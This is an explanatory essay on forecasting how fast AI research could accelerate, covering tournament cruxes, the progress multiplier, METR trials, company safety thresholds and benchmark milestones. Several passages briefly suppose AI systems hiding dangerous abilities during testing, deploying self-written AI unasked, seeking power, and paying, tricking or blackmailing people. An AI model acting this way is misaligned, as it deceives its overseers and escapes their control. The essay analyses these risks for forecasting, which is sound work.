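Some version of this question was the best shared crux, among those due to resolve by 2030, for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question came first for more than seven pairs. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned group growing less worried if testers don't find them.

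The participants disagreed about what the finding would show. Kim, a sceptic, would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI that spreads like a virus would make a hidden disaster much more plausible. Ume, a concerned participant, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a hostile AI able to do all this would be unlikely to reveal it in a test, so an AI that did reveal it would probably be on our side. Both reactions can be consistent, but two people who react in opposite directions can't use the event to settle their argument.

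The resolution criteria are part of the trouble, because they leave the testers to decide what counts as "effective". Some sceptics thought a safety organisation would have an incentive to say that the conditions had technically been met. Another pointed out that an AI might only barely have all three abilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post thought that one reading of the third ability was much harder to meet than the other criteria, because leading models need specialised hardware and servers, which would take a team of human engineers to set up. People who expect AI to be dangerous will tend to imagine an alarming "yes" and others a trivial one, so the two groups may report different updates even though they would react in the same way to the same event.

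### Economic growth and sudden progress

The questions closest to the takeoff debate varied greatly in usefulness. Each pair of figures in this table gives the concerned group's median first, then the sceptics'. Each median was calculated separately, so a row may not match any one person's answers.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Median pair's disagreement |
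|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find the three dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% | narrows 5% |
| Computing power needed for a leading test result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 23% / 0.1% | narrows 1% |
| AI, unasked, writes better AI-writing software and deploys it | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.2% | 21% / 0.1% | narrows 2% |
| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% | narrows 0.1% |
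| World output rises 15% above its previous peak in one year, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | 20% / 0.1% | widens 5% |

Of these, a hundredfold fall in computing needs within a month comes closest to a direct sign of fast takeoff. Nearly everyone agreed that it would be bad news, because they doubted it could happen unless AI had found extraordinary ways to improve its own efficiency. That doubt may be too strong, since people invented the transformer, which by Christiano's reading cut the computing needed for one kind of translation by about that much. The criteria would need to distinguish a human idea from AI improving itself.

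The question about American economic growth, by contrast, was one of six with a VOI of zero for the median member of both groups. More than half of each group didn't think growth was relevant to AI risk, and many didn't consider 4% growth very surprising, since the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Proof that AI had written several review articles and top-ten phone apps on its own also had a VOI of zero for the median participant.

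The question about explosive world growth was the most informative one for the concerned group. For the median member, learning the answer would be 9% as informative as knowing whether a catastrophe will happen. The two groups' forecasts didn't overlap, with the lowest concerned forecast at 15% and the highest sceptical one at about 11%. The question might have been an ideal crux if participants had agreed on which way such growth should move their forecasts of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

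Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, show why. Vincent would put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with explosive growth and 14% without it, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy is probably powerful enough to destroy the world. Stella would put it at 1% with explosive growth and 20% without it. The resolution criteria excluded output from AI outside human control, so Stella treated a question about the size of the economy as one about safety, in which a "yes" meant that people had learned to control very powerful AI.

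This result is compatible with using growth to measure takeoff, as Christiano did, because it concerns only what growth implies about catastrophe. Explosive growth could still be strong evidence about how fast AI's effects arrive. But the result makes it less likely that settling the economic argument would also settle how worried to be about AI.

### Whose opinions count

For both groups, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' best question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, one of them Christiano, would say their probability of catastrophe had halved.

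Participants probably meant that they would treat a change in these people's views as evidence, not that they would simply copy them. If someone whose judgment they trust becomes more worried, something worrying has probably happened. But the two groups rarely trusted the same people. If the alignment researchers changed their minds, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

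Whether the researchers would change their minds was also the most divisive question, expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. That pair consisted of Riley, at 30%, and a sceptic, Claire, whose forecast was one in a billion. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't, while Claire's would stay the same either way. Riley gave the change of mind a 20% chance and Claire only 1%, so by Claire's estimate Riley's forecast would probably move further from hers.

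The two groups' other leading questions also hardly overlapped. The concerned group would learn most from questions about war between major powers, tests for dangerous abilities, and a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to know whether technology capable of killing everyone was on the way, and whether AI had swung an election by itself or shown enough "power-seeking" behaviour for its developer to shut it down. Research into one group's doubts would therefore often do little to resolve the other's.

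These rankings are uncertain because each group had only eleven members. To see how often the order changed, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of eleven from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. Explosive growth stayed at or near the top of the concerned group's list in almost every sample. The sceptics' best question beat each of the others in only about three-quarters of the samples, and much of the order below it was noise.

 

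### Four centuries apart

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. When asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

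The result most relevant to takeoff is that the sceptics seem to expect at least 350 years between AI that beats people at most mental work and AI that dominates the world. They argued that the last few percent of tasks could take very long to automate, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. The concerned participants replied that human-level AI would soon speed up AI research, and that an AI without robots could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it.

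The two dates are still a poor measure of takeoff. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether AI would count as the main force if people deferred to AI advisers that served their interests, or if they slowly turned themselves into artificial intelligences. Two people who expect the same future could give dates centuries apart if they answered this question differently. It would be clearer to ask how many years will pass between the 95% threshold and a higher level of ability.

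The same commenter objected to the focus on extinction, which they thought was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The definition matters, but it doesn't explain most of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%.

The groups came much closer when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and added other disasters, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery:

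| At least one such outcome | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, but some is about which outcome needs explaining. One concerned participant observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. Five independent steps with a 70% chance each have a joint probability of 17%. Whichever outcome a person breaks into steps this way will therefore look unlikely, and no event before 2030 will show which outcome was the right one to break down.

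### Early results

The answer to one of the 2030 questions already appears to be yes. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a simple-looking puzzle about sequences of whole numbers), an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. The criteria require only that someone found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI, which fits Alpöge's work with Claude, but a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers has the final say.

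The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics would gain one bit under the scoring rule of the Olympiad bet. But the question had no value for the median sceptic, and the median pair expected the answer to widen their disagreement slightly. The result should therefore barely affect this argument about catastrophe, even though it astonished mathematicians.

The earlier tournament's forecasts point the other way. Its superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and its experts in 2030. Both dates were too late, but the experts were closer. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that the superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI test results that then occurred. That is a reason to trust superforecasters less on the pace of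 AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much accuracy about 2030 should count when judging forecasts for 2100.

Nobody knows whether people are good at the conditional forecasts on which VOI and VOD depend. Participants twice considered a question about two AI-caused disasters of increasing size. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe, if those disasters happened, was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their views, yet several became less worried that same spring because policymakers had started to pay attention.

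Participants considered each event separately, so the combined value of several answers is also unknown. Thirty questions that each remove 5% of a disagreement won't remove all of it if their answers mostly give the same information. The institute's *conditional trees* project addresses this by asking AI experts to estimate the chance of one event, and then the chance of a second event both if the first happens and if it doesn't. Suppose that a failed safety test would raise someone's probability of catastrophe from 30% to 50% if AI had already shown dangerous abilities, but would leave it at 10% if it hadn't. The test is then worth watching only if AI has shown those abilities, which a list of separate questions wouldn't reveal.

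The institute has also set up a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. Such a panel can test the weakest part of the 2023 method, its reliance on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. If members state in advance how much an event would change their forecasts, and the event then happens, the next survey will show whether their forecasts changed that much.

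## How much AI speeds up AI research: the progress multiplier

Yudkowsky couldn't see how to graph the speed-up in AI research that Christiano wanted to forecast. The *progress multiplier* is an attempt to quantify it as the number of times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would without. It replaces the vaguer question of when AI will "take over" its own improvement. That question suggests the handover will happen on a single day, but AI already does part of the work, and people may go on doing some of it for years.

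*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading AI project, one that uses AI in its research as usual and one that can't use AI from after 2024 to speed up its work. If the second would need five weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier counts only progress from better software, so neither version may train on much more computing power.

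Speeding up most of the work doesn't speed up the whole by the same factor. Suppose that a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days:

$$\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/10}\approx 3.6$$

Even if the 80% took no time, the project would go only five times faster. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which people often use to argue that the multiplier must stay small.

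Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this objection assumes a fixed list of tasks. An AI might be no help at running experiments but very good at choosing them. If researchers learned three times as much from each experiment, the project would advance three times as fast, even though each experiment took as long as before. The reply is sound, but the disagreement is then about how much better than people an AI could be at choosing experiments, which nobody has measured.

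### From milestones to dates

The forecast starts from a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human researcher. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for all of AI research. On a logarithmic scale, a *superintelligent AI researcher* is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the company's median researcher. *Artificial superintelligence* is vastly better than the best people at every mental task.

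For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years people would need without AI help or extra computing power. They then let the multiplier rise smoothly from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If people would need H years and the multiplier rises from a to b, the step takes

$$T=\frac{H}{\ln(b/a)}\left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{b}\right)\ \text{years.}$$

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next | Calendar time by the formula | Median date |
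|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 4.8 months | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 3.6 months | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 1.9 months | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | | April 2028 |

The formula implies that 118 years of human work would take about ten months. The median dates differ slightly from the formula's result because they come from simulations that allow for uncertainty, including a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

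Halving all the multipliers would double the ten months, so their basis matters. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that coding would go about 100 times faster, then estimated how much this would speed up a company that still had to wait for its experiments. The company could give all its computers to the most promising team for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they ruined a run (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). It might lose some of this gain because the AIs would all share the same blind spots. These guesses combine to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5.

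The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher, which felt too high to Kokotajlo and Lifland. They instead used two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24. For one, a survey asked five current or former employees of AI companies how fast progress would be if everyone had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to count software progress alone, then multiplied the result by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the best researcher. The other estimate uses the same 2.5, so the close agreement between the two is weaker support than it appears. The multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder still relies on the method they rejected for the superhuman researcher.

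### The critique and the revised model

The scenario's date for the superhuman coder came from a separate model, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which titotal (2025) criticized at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerns an unjustified curve for AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The curve is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last, and assuming such a curve determines much of the forecast. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at a second or a day.

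Lifland checked the critique for errors and, according to titotal, agreed with some of it and promised to change the write-up. An update in May 2025 had already made Lifland's forecast somewhat later. A further version appeared in June, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood. The forecasters defended the model as the "least bad" one available. They said publishing it let others see and criticise their reasoning, but titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone based decisions on it.

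In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from correcting how the old model handled the multiplier:

- **Diminishing returns.** The old model implied that if AI doubled the pace of research and kept it there, software would grow twice as fast for ever. It ignored the fact that improvements get harder to find.
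- **Help from weaker AI.** The old model gave too much credit to AIs that were only part of the way to a superhuman coder. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and will end at 5, the method put it at about 2.3 halfway there. The new model gives a lower figure, and a programming bug accounted for half of the difference.

The other three years came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, from the computing power that experiments need, and from updated estimates of other quantities.

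Takeoff is also slower in the revised model. Each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before in the old model, but the median in the new one is 1.2 times as long, counting only improvements in AI's judgment about which experiments to run. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, such as AI that helps build chips, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance within three years.

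AI Futures Project acknowledged that these changes to the model had moved its views more than new evidence had. Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed in the following year, and thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the quantities in the model. This limited how much measurement could help resolve the argument, at least at that stage. But people could find the model's errors because its assumptions were explicit, which would not have been possible with only a general claim that AI will soon take over its own development.

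### Grading the forecast

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. Measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. (When the scenario came out, its forecasters' medians were already later than 2027. A discussion in *Comments on AI 2027* gives their median dates for the superhuman coder as 2028, 2030 and 2033, with 2027 as roughly the most likely single year for the model's authors.)

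Some predictions were easy to grade. In the scenario, OpenAI was earning $18 billion a year by then, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The multiplier was much harder to grade. It was behind schedule mainly because the graders had lowered their estimate of what it was when they wrote the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the beginning of that year. AI Futures Project (2026) explained in a comment that a trial showing that AI slowed developers down had come out after the scenario, and that the grade was arguably too harsh. The scenario put the multiplier at 1.9 by the end of 2026, but there is no agreed way to measure it, so the forecasters have to grade that prediction against their own estimate.

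By the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

### Trials with and without AI

The testing group METR ran the trial between February and June 2025, paying experienced open-source programmers to work on their own projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), which is a multiplier of about 0.84. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

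This gap between belief and measurement has affected every later argument about self-reports. The trial covered only coding on projects participants already knew well, with the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the multiplier at an AI company now.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. This time the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the newcomers took 4% less. These are speed-ups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, but the interval around each estimate includes no effect.

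METR doesn't trust these results, because by then many programmers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another did none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and couldn't tell how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

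The more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who refuse are likely to be the ones it helps most. METR has suggested shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign AI use by person rather than by task, but this would make it even harder to recruit AI enthusiasts.

### Surveys and lines of code

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, but they again depend on what people believe about AI's effect on their work. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

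Anthropic's internal surveys show faster growth, from a 1.25-fold speed-up in coding to a fourfold one in seven months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses such figures to forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up, since a speed-up of 1 means no help, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is now 2, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that the company would reach this point at a speed-up of 20. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The forecast is about nine months if the speed-up starts at the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff and the remainder doubles every 3.5 months. It is 33 months if the speed-up starts at 1.2, at the upper end of METR's second trial, and the remainder doubles every five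 months.

The update argues that the trend is informative even if staff exaggerate, provided that they don't exaggerate more over time. Whether that holds depends on the kind of exaggeration. If staff overstated their speed by 50% in both surveys, the true multipliers were 0.83 and 2.7. AI was then slowing them down at first, as it did in METR's trial. The multiplier minus 1 was therefore negative at the first survey, so it has no doubling time.

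In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and said that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It recommended that Anthropic also publish other kinds of evidence.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did in the years up to 2025. Kwa (2026) tries to estimate how much more research this represents, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree with the conclusions. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and code and other work can partly replace each other as in a standard Cobb-Douglas production function, then eight times the code gives √8, or about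 2.8, times the research output per person.

The estimate hardly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, in this case between code and other work:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers would have written eight times as much only if it had become extremely quick to write, which would free most of their time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they would have moved much of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the increase. Anthropic could show which row is closest by publishing how its researchers now spend their time. If σ were zero, as in Amdahl's law, researchers would have no use for more than twice as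 much code, however fast they could write it.

All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Programmers in METR's first trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, near the middle of that range, gives 4.4, which corresponds to a gain in research of about 2 in one of Kwa's more cautious models. People may also write code they barely need because AI makes it easy or enjoyable. At METR, someone redid a project's whole statistical analysis for a single check. After considering these problems, Kwa arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5 for the gain in research.

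### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies have also written research acceleration into their safety policies, and how they define it can determine which precautions they take. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, sets two alternative tests. The first is met if the company's AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities, and automated research could plausibly explain much of the doubling. Anthropic compares the rate both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

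A footnote defines doubling as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and software efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still triples, software must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress. The threshold therefore corresponds to a multiplier of about 3 by Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, which counts only software.

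Doubling the speed of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its definition in April because readers could take the earlier wording to mean either. The difference is large under a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa cites, in which the speed of research is labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, 2.83 times the labour gives only 1.77 times the speed, and doubling the speed takes 3.5 times the labour. Making software improve three times as fast, as in Anthropic's example, would take more than seven times the labour.

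OpenAI set a higher threshold than Anthropic in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The "critical" level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a speed-up, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The lower level, "high," requires an effect like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's test but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

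In April 2026, Anthropic described its acceleration due to AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling, in a passage that Kwa quotes. SiliconANGLE reports that by August the company still didn't think it had reached that threshold, but was less confident of this than before. It also saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR had already objected that the February report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

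### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe the second project in the definition, because no AI company runs a copy of itself that doesn't use AI. Epoch AI had the same problem when it studied how much work engineers were getting done with AI. It had no data on how long the work would have taken without AI, so it relied on noisy estimates from language models.

Comparing a company with its own past doesn't solve this, because staff and computing power have grown and the easy improvements have already been made. If software progress would have slowed to half its earlier speed without AI, a multiplier of 2 would keep it at that earlier speed, and someone looking only at the speed would conclude that AI had made no difference. This company wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires progress to be faster than in the past.

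A company could ask one team to work without AI for six months, but the team would still benefit from ideas and tools that other teams had developed with AI. Its members might also be out of practice at writing code by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition gives new researchers time to adapt, and bases the size of the imaginary staff on earlier hiring trends, in case the real company has stopped hiring because of AI. It also lets the project without AI study AI systems and use them to produce training data, since otherwise it could hardly do AI research. These rules make the comparison fairer but harder to carry out. Even Howard's clairvoyant, who sees everything that happens, would have to judge what would have happened at the imaginary company.

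The definition has the most trouble with very capable AI. If an AI makes a discovery that people could never have made, no number of weeks of unaided work would match it, and the multiplier is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't sure how to handle this. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches a million by 2035. They suggest reading that figure as a rough average over fields where the true multiplier is a thousand and fields where it is infinite.

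### What a known multiplier would leave open

Even a perfect measurement of the multiplier would describe only one moment. Two people could agree that it is 2 today and still disagree about whether better AI will raise it faster than improvements get harder to find. They could also disagree about how faster AI research would affect the rest of the world. The multiplier doesn't measure economic growth or danger, so it can't show whether Kokotajlo is right to worry that people might lose control before growth picks up.

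Forecasting how long the progress multiplier takes to rise from 2 to 10 gets closer to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano than forecasting a medal or a single year's growth. In *AI 2027*, this rise takes about half a year. Christiano guessed in 2021 that AI would need about a year to become twice as impactful around the time it overtook human researchers. If the multiplier doubled once a year, it would take more than two years to go from 2 to 10, although he expected later doublings to be shorter.

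To resolve such a question, one group would have to measure the multiplier repeatedly with the same method. A method that always gave half the true value would still show how quickly the multiplier was doubling, but it would date the start and end of the measured period too late. If the method's error changed as AI improved, as happened in METR's second trial, a fast takeoff could look slow.

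## Milestones that were reached without settling the argument

Nobody can observe how fast an AI company would progress without AI, so forecasters often prefer milestones that anyone can check, such as an exam score or the share of code that AI writes. AI has passed several that once looked decisive, including gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three other milestones, in general ability, programming and learning from scratch, show how a forecasting question can be resolved, or stay unresolved, without changing anyone's mind about takeoff.

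### "Weakly general AI" and an old video game

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters when a single AI system would pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. By February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought AI had passed three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026):

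| Test | Standard | Passed by, on Mollick's count |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass for human in a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 90% correct | GPT-3 |
| SAT, the American college entrance exam | Beat three-quarters of students in mathematics, working from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | None yet |

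*Montezuma's Revenge* (1984) has rare rewards, which made it a standard challenge for programs that learned games by trial and error. The companies that build large language models now have little reason to test them on it, though their models have finished longer games. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra's review of her own forecasts, Claude Opus 4.7 beat *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps spread over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable beat *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Neither result counts, because the question names *Montezuma's Revenge*.

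The Turing test has also become less useful as a milestone. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, last took place in 2019. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous". Anthony's question avoids this problem because it requires only a test of the same type, but Metaculus's administrators have had to infer what that type was from transcripts of old contests. The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the silver-prize test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the AI fail.

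Mollick also counts passes by three different models, while the question requires one system to pass every test. A newer model could presumably pass the first three by itself, but someone would have to check this and then have the same model learn the game.

Metaculus's expected date for "weak AGI" has moved later even as AI has improved (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as versatile as a person). The date was October 18, 2025 when a user opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* By July 2025 the median forecast was May 2, 2027, and by October it had slipped another five and a half months, to October 17, 2027. One Manifold trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the Atari game and the single-system rule. By contrast, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that AI had met the question in spirit by about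 2020 and that only the game was keeping it open. The question was still open in February 2026 and is scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2200.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be "writing essentially all of the code" in twelve. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

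Amodei didn't specify whose code his forecast covered. Fortune (2025) took it to be all the code that anyone produces. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the forecast, used the more charitable reading that he meant Anthropic's own code. By then, Amodei had made a remark to the software executive Marc Benioff that journalists reasonably took to mean Anthropic had reached 90%. Redwood Research concluded that it hadn't. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades predictions, also lists the forecast as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

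Even at one company, the share of code written by AI depends on whether one counts everything AI generates, only what programmers accept into the company's shared code, or only what reaches customers. A script that someone runs once and deletes adds only to the first total. Whoever counts also needs a rule for lines that AI drafted and a person rewrote. These choices can change the share a lot. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study which found that AI agents produce more code without producing more finished software, because people can't review the code quickly enough.

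By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, AI's share can be roughly estimated from the eightfold rise in code shipped per engineer. If engineers still write as much by hand as before, AI's share is seven-eighths, or 87.5%. It is 90% if they write a fifth less by hand, and 95% if they write 60% less. Amodei's prediction of 90% has therefore probably come true for his own company, somewhat late. The same calculation isn't possible for the whole world, because most organisations don't publish how much code they write.

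AI Forecast Ledger gives Amodei's forecast the same grade as the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. A hit-or-miss grade doesn't show how late each one was. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months by how far off they were and found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. That is a good record for predicting AI's general direction, but a one-year error is very large for a forecast of three to six months. In an interview with Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". No result in September 2025 could have contradicted a forecast with that much tolerance.

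### ARC-AGI and the residual gap

The AI researcher François Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well an AI learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes their purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between present AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

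When OpenAI's o3 model scored above 85% on the first version of the test in December 2024, Chollet said that passing the test wasn't the same as reaching AGI. He said people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

The foundation then released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored 3% in spring 2025. The best entry in that year's public competition, which requires programs to run cheaply, scored 24%. By year's end, the best AI of any kind had reached 54%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the next competition scored 91.25%.

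Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. People could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the testers connected the model to the games. According to Faisal, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the more favourable connection.

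The software that connects a model to a test is called a *harness*. With the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a harness that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories. This harness tripled the score of the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

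ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% with one and 98.4% with the other. There is a good case for the higher score, since a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. But a forecaster who asked in March whether AI would score above 90% by October would have needed to specify the harness, and the more favourable one wasn't yet part of the official test.

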